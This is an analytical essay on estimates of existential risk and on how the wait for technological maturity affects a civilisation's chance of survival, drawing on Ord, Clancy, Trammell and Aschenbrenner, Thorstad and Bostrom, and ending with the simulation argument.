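Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is for the hundred years after his book appeared, though writers often give the end date as 2100. He says it is meant to show only the right order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that readers could still anchor on it too strongly. The figure remains in wide use. In a lecture dated 21 May 2026 and published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister quoted it as the odds of human extinction, although it also covers other existential catastrophes.

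The tournament gave participants more time and better incentives. Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the organisers recruited 170 people, about half of them superforecasters. Participants debated first within their own group and then with the other, revised their forecasts, and could win prizes for accuracy on questions that would be answered early. Clancy considers the results the best forecasts anyone could feasibly produce. Yet few participants changed their minds, and the two groups' final forecasts were far apart.

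It isn't obvious which group to trust. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, which slightly favours the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement also questioned how the experts came to take part. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within about two years, and no one has a track record of predicting eighty years ahead.

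How a question is asked can affect the answer more than either problem. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the organisers had not tested this.

Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* notes that Ord's estimate is 16 times the superforecasters' and about 2.5 times the experts'. These ratios fall to 13 and 2.2 when all the estimates cover a full century. Some of the remaining difference arises because only Ord includes catastrophes short of extinction.

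A few researchers have tried to estimate the risk without judging particular hazards. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, concludes from a version of the doomsday argument that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2% per year, or 18% per century. The doomsday argument treats us as typical among all the humans who will ever live. We would be unusually early if humanity had an enormous future, so the argument takes our position as evidence for a shorter one. This reasoning is disputed, and it would not show which hazard to expect.

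The estimates of total risk per century in Aird's database have a mean of 18% and a median of 17.6%. These averages are less reliable than they look, because they mix estimates of extinction with Rees's estimate of the collapse of civilisation, and because, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. One of the lowest estimates is the philosopher Will MacAskill's 1% for existential risk in the twenty-first century.

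### The risk without AI

To compare a long wait for advanced AI with a short one, we need the background risk, which leaves out the danger of AI itself. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. Simple subtraction from his total gives 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, or 6.7%. This is slightly too low, because it treats the dangers as if they could never overlap. If the AI risk and the other risks are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply, which leaves:

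1 − (1 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/10) = 7.4%

Ord's own breakdown allows a check. It includes about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 50 for a group of "other" human-made risks, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Together these come to 5.5%. He also includes unforeseen human-made risks, which he ranks close to engineered pandemics. If these were also 1 in 30, the non-AI risks would combine to nearly 9%, and adding AI would bring the total to about 18%, still roughly one in six. Ord's background risk is therefore between 7% and 9% per century. Given how he describes his numbers, looking for more precision would be unwise.

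The same calculation gives a background risk of about 16% per century for the Oxford survey, where the median for extinction by AI was 5%. For the tournament's superforecasters, who put extinction by AI at 0.38% by 2100, it gives about 0.8%. But their medians for nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to only about 0.1% per century. Medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for the total, so the superforecasters' background risk could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 0.8% per century.

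Engineered pathogens account for much of the disagreement about background risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with the view of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered extinction from this source extremely unlikely in a 2017 paper. Their annual figure for biological warfare and terrorism, as listed in Aird's database, is equivalent to about 0.02% per century. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, gives 0.0002% for extinction by engineered pandemics, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Fodor says nobody should take his own number very seriously either.

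### Clancy's annual rate

Subtracting AI risk from a forecast of total risk by 2100 doesn't quite give the risk to a civilisation that is still waiting for AI. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 will put little probability on a man-made plague in 2090, because by then AI may have eliminated the threat or killed everyone. Their forecast will therefore understate how dangerous the century would be if AI never came.

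Clancy corrects for this. He wanted to know whether faster science does more harm than good, since it would let small groups design lethal viruses sooner. He therefore needed an estimate of the annual risk of extinction from engineered pathogens in a world that AI has not transformed.

He first estimates the probability each group gives to present conditions ending before 2100, either through extinction from something other than an engineered pathogen or through transformative AI. He uses forecasts that world economic output will grow by more than 15% in at least one year as a sign of transformative AI. The experts give a 5.1% chance to other extinctions and a 25% chance to rapid growth, for a total of 30.1%. He then assumes that engineered pandemics happen only while present conditions last. If the experts' overall forecast of extinction by an engineered pathogen is 1%, their forecast for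 a world where present conditions last until 2100 must be 1%/(1 − 0.301), or 1.43%.

The next step is to spread this risk over the years in which it exists. Clancy assumes that nobody can yet build a pathogen that could cause extinction. He infers from forecasts of smaller pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that the danger will begin in about 2037 or 2038. If the total risk over *n* years is *P* and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

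| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of extinction by an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that present conditions end by 2100 | 30.1% | 3.65% |
| Forecast if present conditions last | 1.43% | 0.01% |
| Start of the danger | 2037 | 2038 |
| Annual risk from then on | 0.0229% | 0.00016% |
| The same risk over a century | 2.3% | 0.016% |

The last row applies Clancy's annual rates over a hundred years. His correction raises the experts' figure by more than 40% but barely changes the superforecasters', because they don't expect the world to change much. The two groups' annual rates differ by a factor of about 140.

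The experts' result is fragile. Only 14 of them were specialists in biosecurity, and the 25% for rapid growth comes from a different group, the specialists in AI. The assumption that engineered pandemics cannot happen after a transformation also makes the correction as large as possible. If AI helped people design viruses before anyone had defences, part of the 1% would come from the transformed world, and the rate without AI would be lower.

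These rates cover a single hazard. The experts also put the risk of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% by 2100, which brings their background risk to about 3% per century before counting other dangers. Elsewhere, Clancy derives a broader annual rate of 0.08% from Ord's book by subtracting the risk from AI and spreading the remaining 1/15 over the years to 2100. Spread over the hundred years Ord had in mind, the same risk would be 0.07% a year.

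### From this century to later ones

Estimates of the background risk for this century range from about 0.1% to 16%. A rate of 10% is somewhat above what Ord's figures imply and far above the superforecasters' range. A rate of 1% is close to the top of the superforecasters' range and below the experts' range. The evidence doesn't justify choosing a single value between 0.1% and 16%, because the disagreement is mostly about technologies that nobody has built yet.

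The natural rate can be extended to future centuries because asteroids will keep arriving about as often as before, and two thousand centuries of survival are evidence about the next hundred. There is no similar basis for extending a judgement about the twenty-first century. Ord's 1 in 6, for example, already assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the risk, and he thinks the risk would be about twice as high otherwise. More than half of it comes from AI, whose arrival is a single transition, so applying the full 1 in 6 to every century would count that transition repeatedly.

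The tournament forecasts imply that the risk changes even within this century. Clancy used the experts' unadjusted answers to calculate the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. It is 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% from then until 2100. He warns that these changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. But over a hundred years, the middle rate would give a 30% chance of such a pandemic, and the last rate would give 5%.

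## Does the risk stay the same on the way to maturity?

We can apply one century's estimate of risk to the next only if we know what produces the danger. A civilisation that develops faster is safer if danger builds up over time, but speed may make no difference if the danger comes from particular inventions.

### State risks and step risks

A state risk accumulates with the time spent in some condition, and an asteroid impact is a typical example. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The first atomic bomb test was a step risk as people then understood it. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the first one would have done so whether it took place in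 1945 or 1995.

One technology can bring both kinds of risk, as nuclear weapons did. The danger of igniting the atmosphere ended with the first successful test, but the stockpiles that followed created a risk of nuclear war that has accumulated ever since.

To reach maturity, a civilisation must survive all the time it spends waiting and every dangerous step on the way. If Λ is the total state hazard (the hazard rate added up over all the centuries before maturity) and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the risks of the separate steps, then:

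chance of reaching maturity = exp(−Λ) × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

Suppose that maturity is ten centuries away, the state risk is 10% per century, and the civilisation must take three steps with a 5% risk each. It has a 35% chance of surviving the wait and an 86% chance of surviving the steps, so its chance of reaching maturity is 30%. If progress slows to half the speed, the wait becomes 20 centuries and the chance of surviving it drops to 12%. The steps are as dangerous as before, so the overall chance drops to 10%. Doubling the original speed would raise the overall chance to 51%, but faster progress could never raise it above the 86% chance of surviving the steps.

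If the state risk were only 0.01% per century, about the natural level, halving the speed would lower the chance of reaching maturity by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With so little added risk, slowing down would help if people used the time to make the steps safer.

The EA Forum page argues that most existential risk comes from steps, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. This argument is too hasty, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics are human-made but remain possible for as long as somebody has the means to cause them. AI, the clearest example of a step risk, accounts for more than half of the total in Ord's estimates. But engineered pandemics, the largest specific danger in the remainder, look more like a state risk.

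### When the danger depends on the level of technology

State risk can change as technology advances. A society that can engineer viruses but cannot yet make vaccines quickly is in more danger than one that can do neither or both. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. If *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level and d*A*/d*t* the speed of progress, the total is the integral of δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) over *A*. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total.

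Suppose a civilisation must spend five centuries at each of three levels of technology, with hazard rates of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02 per century. The total hazard is 0.75, which gives a 47% chance of reaching maturity. Doubling the speed halves the total hazard to 0.375 and raises the chance to 69%. Now suppose the hazard rates depend on the date instead of the level, perhaps because relations between states are slowly improving. Doubling the speed then raises the chance only to 56%, because the civilisation must still live through the five most dangerous centuries.

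Faster progress can raise the hazard in the present century while lowering the total hazard before maturity. Suppose a civilisation is about to spend five centuries at a hazard rate of 0.01 per century, followed by five at 0.10, before it matures. An invention that lets it skip the safer period would make the present century ten times as dangerous, but would lower the total hazard from 0.55 to 0.50. In this model the civilisation has to pass through the dangerous period either way, so delay only adds to the risk.

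Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how acceleration affects the chance that humanity never suffers a human-made existential catastrophe. They assume that technology keeps advancing without limit. If the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough that its total over all time is finite, any acceleration lowers that total. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is already certain, so acceleration cannot make it more likely, and a permanent acceleration might make the total finite. Stagnation guarantees catastrophe because it leaves humanity exposed to the same positive hazard rate for ever. Even returning to the technology of 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower, would mostly mean going through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

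Their conclusion holds more widely when the goal is to reach maturity, because only the hazard before maturity counts, and that is finite even if the total hazard over all time is infinite. A civilisation that is certain to destroy itself eventually can still improve its chance of maturing first by moving faster.

The model assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x*, which stands for safety measures, falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² however fast technology advances. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the chance of surviving for ever is 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the chance is zero. The same acceleration lowers the chance of reaching maturity from 17% to 10%, if maturity means *A* = 10. But if *A* grew as (1 + *t*)^10, the civilisation would mature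 so soon that its chance of reaching maturity would rise to 46%.

### Can a richer society buy safety?

The basic model doesn't explain why the hazard rate would ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. If *A* is the most that society could consume and *x* is the fraction it does consume, the hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. New technology therefore raises the hazard rate unless society consumes a smaller fraction of what it could. They assume that β is greater than α, so society can always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

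At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and the hazard rate rises. As society gets richer, more consumption adds less to welfare and people have more to lose in a catastrophe. The planner begins to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the claim that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

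Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the risk falls fast enough, which requires γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be greater than 1. (At exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare.) When γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten a civilisation's expected lifespan, because a civilisation that stagnated at a primitive level might have lasted much longer, though it would never have matured.

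In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate begins to fall around 2049, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, because today's hazard rate is a modelling assumption taken from the Stern Review. Under the paper's long-run formula, the hazard rate eventually halves only about once every 170 years, so it would take more than a thousand years to fall from its peak to 0.1% per century.

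*High risk, low reward* raises several objections to a version of this argument that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, in which danger grew with consumption. Thorstad points out that people who expect high existential risk mostly fear engineered pathogens and AI, which come from new technology. The later model largely meets this objection, because in it technology raises the hazard rate directly.

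Another objection is that more labour cannot always make society safer. To be fully safe from asteroids, people would need a way to deflect them, but some of those most worried about existential risk oppose developing this technology because somebody could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. The later model does not resolve this objection, because it sets β greater than α and so assumes that safety is always affordable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

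Thorstad also doubts that real societies would spend the optimal amount. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it, and politicians who face frequent elections have little reason to protect distant generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can partly answer this, because risk in their model can rise and then fall however heavily the planner discounts the future. But the model has only one planner, so it leaves out competition between countries. In conference slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list optimal policy among the assumptions a person must accept to favour faster AI development on their argument, and they name Shulman and Thornley as authors who disagree with that assumption.

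### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put back a ball they have drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than any particular care or wisdom in choosing technologies.

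If each invention carries its own chance of disaster, a civilisation's chance of reaching maturity depends on how many inventions it needs to make. With a 0.1% risk per invention, a civilisation that needs 100 risky inventions has a 90% chance of reaching maturity, and one that needs 1,000 has a 37% chance. These chances are the same whether the work takes 200 years or 20,000.

A civilisation could avoid the danger by leaving some technologies undeveloped, but then it might never mature. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Since maturity means having close to the maximum feasible capabilities, a civilisation that matures must have developed most possible technologies. It can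 still choose the order, for example by developing vaccines before the means to design viruses.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both this picture and state risk with a single formula. They suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to the speed, so the total hazard at that level is proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 0, which is pure state risk, doubling the speed halves the total hazard. When ζ is 1, which is the urn with a fixed risk per ball, it makes no difference. When ζ is 2, it doubles the total hazard, perhaps because people testing many new technologies at once have less chance to learn from each result.

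If there is also state risk, the safest speed may lie between the extremes. Suppose at the present speed a civilisation would accumulate a state hazard of 1.0 and a hazard of 0.25 from new inventions before maturity, with ζ = 2 for the inventions. The total of 1.25 gives a 29% chance of reaching maturity. At double the speed, each hazard is 0.5 and the chance rises to 37%, but at four times the speed the total is 1.25 again. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Earlier models assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe, which is false if any risky technology already exists.

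Bostrom's main example describes a state risk with a very high hazard rate, so it does not fit neatly into the category of step risk. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. The danger would have come from living in a world where anyone could build a bomb, rather than from the discovery itself, and it would have lasted until somebody found a defence or people lost the ability to make bombs. A faster civilisation might find a defence sooner, but it would have to do so within years rather than centuries.

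### What would protect a civilisation from a black ball

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

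Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. If a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with ordinary materials, the police would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before the discovery. More limited measures could protect against particular dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

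These conditions change the step risk *s* itself. The same invention might be almost certain to destroy a semi-anarchic world but fairly harmless in a well-policed one. Speed then matters again, because institutions take time to build. Suppose a civilisation will draw a black ball in five centuries, just before maturity, and will survive it only if protective institutions are in place by then. If these arrive at random after an average of five centuries, they have a 63% chance of being ready in time. With a state risk of 10% per century, the civilisation's chance of reaching maturity is 37%. If technology advances twice as fast but institutions do not, the civilisation is more likely to survive until the draw but less likely to be ready for it, and its chance of reaching maturity falls to 30%. With a state risk of 20% per century, the same acceleration raises that chance from 21% to 23%.

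Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Most such events would delay maturity without preventing it. A separate version covers existential catastrophe, and a person could accept the main version while rejecting that one.

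### The time of perils

If the hazard rate is high now but will fall steeply within a few centuries, a long wait for maturity need not be fatal. Bostrom lists several reasons why the coming centuries might be a critical phase. If people survive the creation of superintelligent AI, it might guide civilisation with much greater foresight. Self-sustaining space colonies might spread humanity too widely for one disaster to destroy it. And if people develop most revolutionary technologies within the next several centuries, any that were bound to cause an existential disaster would have done so by then.

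Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value need this time of perils hypothesis. In his Simple Model, where the risk is constant and every century has the same value *v*, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth only *f* × *v*, however high the risk is. Eliminating a 20% risk removes twenty times as much danger as eliminating a 1% risk, but the future it protects is on average only a twentieth as long. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the result only a little. Even if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth just 4.5 times the value of the present century.

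The result changes if the risk later falls. Let the risk per century be *r* for *N* centuries and a much lower *r*ₗ afterwards. The chance of surviving the first *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*, and reducing this century's risk by the fraction *f* raises that chance by *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). If humanity survives them, its future is worth (1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ centuries on average. The table gives Thorstad's values for a one-tenth reduction in a 20% risk, in multiples of the value of the present century. The second column is this report's own calculation.

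| Length of the perils | Chance of surviving them | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if later risk is 0.1% | Value if later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(His text gives the value of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula agrees with the table.) The value is large only if the perils are short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on safety, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might sensibly spend the money on enjoying the time left.

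One reply is that a person can value the reduction highly without being sure of the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who gives a 10% probability to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century would value the reduction at 16 centuries or more, though Thorstad would want an argument for the 10%.

A civilisation can still have a good chance of reaching maturity when the later risk is much higher than Thorstad's argument requires. The civilisation in the earlier example needs a hundred centuries to mature and faces a 10% risk in each of the first three. Its chance of maturing is 72% if the later risk is 0.01% per century, 66% if it is 0.1%, and 28% if it is 1%. Lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only six percentage points to that chance, although it makes the future after the perils ten times as long on average. If maturity comes before the perils end, the later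 risk doesn't affect the chance of reaching it.

This weakens some of Thorstad's doubts about how the perils might end. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord describes it as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks these hopes lack detail and tries to put a limit on how much unity could help. He says that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so joining them under one government would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most twenty. He thinks this falls orders of magnitude short of what the hypothesis needs. But if unity did reduce the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would rise from 1 in 5 billion to 37%. The weak point is the assumption that governments which care about twenty times as many people will make the world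 twenty times safer. A further obstacle to patience is that voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

Space settlement looks less promising. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. Thorstad replies that distance protects best against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of the total risk in Ord's estimates. Settlements might also help with climate change, but hostile AI or a deliberately spread pathogen could reach more than one planet. If self-sustaining colonies need technology close to maturity, they can't protect a civilisation during most of the wait. Bostrom's suggestion that dangerous inventions will run out has the same problem, because a civilisation that has made them all is already mature.

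### Plateaus and repeated collapse

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Bostrom thinks this would need a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced society but too weak to kill everybody. He expects the pattern to end eventually, because each cycle brings some chance of extinction and some chance of reaching the posthuman stage. If those chances stay the same in every cycle, the odds of each outcome depend only on their ratio. For example, if each cycle brings a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of reaching the posthuman stage, civilisation has a one in six chance of eventually becoming posthuman, and the pattern lasts just over eight cycles on average.

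The number of times a civilisation has to return to dangerous technology may matter more than the length of each setback. Suppose the dangerous period lasts three centuries, with a 10% risk of destruction in each. A civilisation then has a 73% chance of surviving it. If it collapses twice near the end and has to start the period again each time, its chance falls to 39%, even if the collapses themselves don't cause extinction. If each collapse is also followed by ten centuries without advanced technology, at a natural risk of 0.01% per century, the chance falls by less than another 0.1 percentage points.

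Bostrom considers a plateau, in which technology stops advancing before the posthuman stage, unlikely. The laws of physics seem to allow a posthuman civilisation, and a long series of difficult but achievable steps would only delay it. To cause a plateau, complexity would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, or a decision to give up technological development would have to apply everywhere and last for tens of thousands of years.

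A temporary plateau lengthens the wait for maturity, and the danger this adds depends on the risk per century during the plateau. Pausing for 50 centuries at a risk of 10% per century leaves a 0.5% chance of surviving the pause. At 0.1% per century, the chance is 95%. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, for instance under a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance. These powers resemble the ones he later proposed as protection against black balls. Institutions that let a civilisation survive dangerous inventions could therefore also stop it from ever maturing.

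*The Future of Humanity* states that the cumulative probability of posthumanity, like that of extinction, rises steadily over time. This is consistent with a longer wait lowering the chance of maturity. The chance that a civilisation has become posthuman by a given date can only rise as the date moves later, because the total for a later date includes every earlier success. (Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might later return to a human condition.) But that chance need not reach 100%. In the earlier case of a random wait that averages 100 centuries, at a risk of 10% per century, the chance of having reached maturity is 5.9% after ten centuries and 7.8% after twenty, and it never exceeds the overall figure of about 9%. With an average wait of 200 centuries, it would still rise steadily, but only to 4.5%.

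## How long a wait would make the simulation argument's first possibility true?

The first possibility in the simulation argument is that almost no civilisation at our level survives to become technologically mature. A civilisation that must wait 100 centuries at a risk of 10% per century has a 1 in 38,000 chance of reaching maturity. Even if only 1 civilisation in 38,000 matured, most people with lives like ours would still be living in simulations if the mature civilisations ran enough of them. How rare success must be for the first possibility to be true depends on how people are counted in the argument.

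### How the argument counts people

Bostrom's 2003 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, and that a posthuman civilisation would have enormous computing power. Bostrom estimates that an ancestor-simulation, which recreates the whole mental history of humanity, would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could run an ancestor-simulation in about a millionth of a second.

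The argument then needs three quantities:

- f_P, the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that survive to reach the posthuman stage
- N, the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs
- H, the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage

For every civilisation, there are on average H people outside simulations and f_P × N × H people inside them. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is therefore:

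f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

H appears in every term, so it cancels. Bostrom also splits N into f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to do it, and N_I, the average number that these interested civilisations run:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose half of all civilisations mature, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. The product is 500, so f_sim is 500/501, or 99.8%.

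The three possibilities follow from the size of N_I. If f_sim is not close to one, the product f_P × f_I × N_I cannot be large. N_I is enormous, so f_P or f_I must be close to zero. Either almost no civilisations mature, or almost no mature civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Bostrom adds a "bland indifference principle" to turn the last possibility into a claim about ourselves. Under this principle, if a fraction *x* of people with our kind of experiences live in simulations, and we have no information about whether we do, our credence that we live in one should be *x*.

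Bostrom remarks that the argument assumes no particular time-scale, and works equally well for someone who thinks the posthuman stage is hundreds of thousands of years away. This is correct, because the formula has no term for time, so at least one of the three possibilities holds however long the wait. But the wait helps to determine f_P, so it affects which possibility we should believe. If every civilisation had to wait 2,000 centuries at a risk of destruction of 0.01% per century, which is about the level of natural risk, 82% would reach maturity. At 10% per century, fewer than 1 in 10⁹¹ would.

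### How small the fraction must be

Let K be f_I × N_I, the average number of ancestor-simulations per posthuman civilisation, including the civilisations that run none. Then there are f_P × K people inside simulations for every person outside. The calculations below use K = 10⁹, a round number for illustration. On Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could run that many simulations in about 17 minutes.

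If 99.9% of civilisations fail to reach technological maturity, simulated people still outnumber the rest by a million to one (f_P × K) and make up 99.9999% of all people (f_sim). If all but 1 in 38,000 fail, the ratio falls to about 26,600 to one.

Solving the formula for f_P gives f_P = f_sim / ((1 − f_sim) × K), and the wait that produces this fraction is ln(1/f_P)/λ. The table assumes that every civilisation faces the same constant risk and the same wait.

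| Share of people who live in simulations | Fraction of civilisations that mature | Wait at 10% per century | Wait at 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10 million | 153 centuries | 1,600 centuries |
| 50% | 1 in a billion | 197 centuries | 2,060 centuries |
| 1% | 1 in 99 billion | 240 centuries | 2,520 centuries |

These waits depend on the logarithm of K, so they grow slowly as K increases. Ten times as many simulations would lengthen each wait by 22 centuries at a 10% risk of destruction per century, or by 229 centuries at 1%.

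In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris gives a reason to think that K is small. A posthuman civilisation might itself be simulated, in which case running its own simulations could overload the computers it depends on or lead whoever controls them to shut it down. Harris concludes that almost all mature civilisations would refrain from running simulations. If this fear stopped all but one in a million, K would fall from a billion to a thousand. At a 10% risk of destruction per century, the wait in the bottom row would then fall from 240 centuries to 109. Harris also suggests that surviving to an advanced stage is some evidence that a civilisation responds sensibly to such dangers. A long and dangerous wait might therefore lower f_I as well as f_P, because the few survivors would be unusually cautious.

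Bostrom sometimes words the first possibility more loosely, as in the abstract of the 2003 paper, where humanity is "very likely to become extinct" before the posthuman stage. Most people would call a 99% chance of failure very likely, and at a risk of 10% per century, the chance reaches 99% after only 44 centuries. But if one civilisation in a hundred matured, f_sim would still be 99.99999%, so the loosely worded first possibility and the third would both be true. This is consistent with the argument, whose conclusion is only that at least one of the possibilities is true. For the poor prospects of civilisations to be a reason to doubt that we live in a simulation, "close to zero" has to mean small compared with 1/K, which takes a wait of about 240 centuries.

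The loose wording is also about humanity, whereas f_P is about all civilisations. A draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), stated the first possibility as a near-certainty that humanity will go extinct too early. It equated that probability with the fraction of civilisations that fail, unless we have evidence that ours is special. The published paper starts with f_P and derives humanity's prospects from it. If virtually no species at our level matures, we have no good reason to expect that ours will. But if humanity is likely to go extinct, it doesn't follow that f_P is low. In Bostrom's example, astronomers discover that a giant asteroid is about to hit Earth. Humanity would then very likely die out, but we might conclude that we had been exceptionally unlucky, and f_P could still be high.

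### Why a few quick civilisations matter

The 240-century figure assumes that all civilisations are alike, but some will develop faster or more safely than others. f_P is the average of their chances of survival. As with an uncertain wait, nearly all of that average comes from the civilisations with the best chances.

Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 civilisations need 1,000 centuries to reach technological maturity, the other needs only ten, and all face a 10% risk of destruction per century. The slow civilisations have practically no chance of reaching maturity. The quick ones have a 35% chance, which makes f_P about 0.035% and still leaves 349,000 people inside simulations for every person outside. For f_sim to fall to 1%, fewer than 1 in 35 billion civilisations would have to be quick.

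Differences in risk have the same effect. If every civilisation waits 240 centuries but one in a million faces only the natural risk of 0.01% per century, that minority is enough to keep f_sim at 99.9%.

The required average wait can be far longer when waits vary. If each civilisation matures at random after an average wait of *m* centuries, f_P is again 1/(1 + λ*m*). At a risk of 10% per century, the average wait would then have to be about 94 trillion years, thousands of times the age of the universe, to bring f_sim down to 1%. If maturity instead requires ten breakthroughs in sequence, few civilisations finish early, and the average wait has to be about 110,000 years.

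Attrition can therefore make the first possibility true only if waits are very long nearly everywhere. The first possibility could also be true if nearly every civilisation met a barrier that almost none survived. A single barrier would have to destroy all but 1 in 99 billion civilisations, but ten in a row could have the same effect if each destroyed 92% of those that reached it. Barriers can also add to attrition. One that destroys 99.9% of civilisations reduces the necessary wait from 240 centuries to 175.

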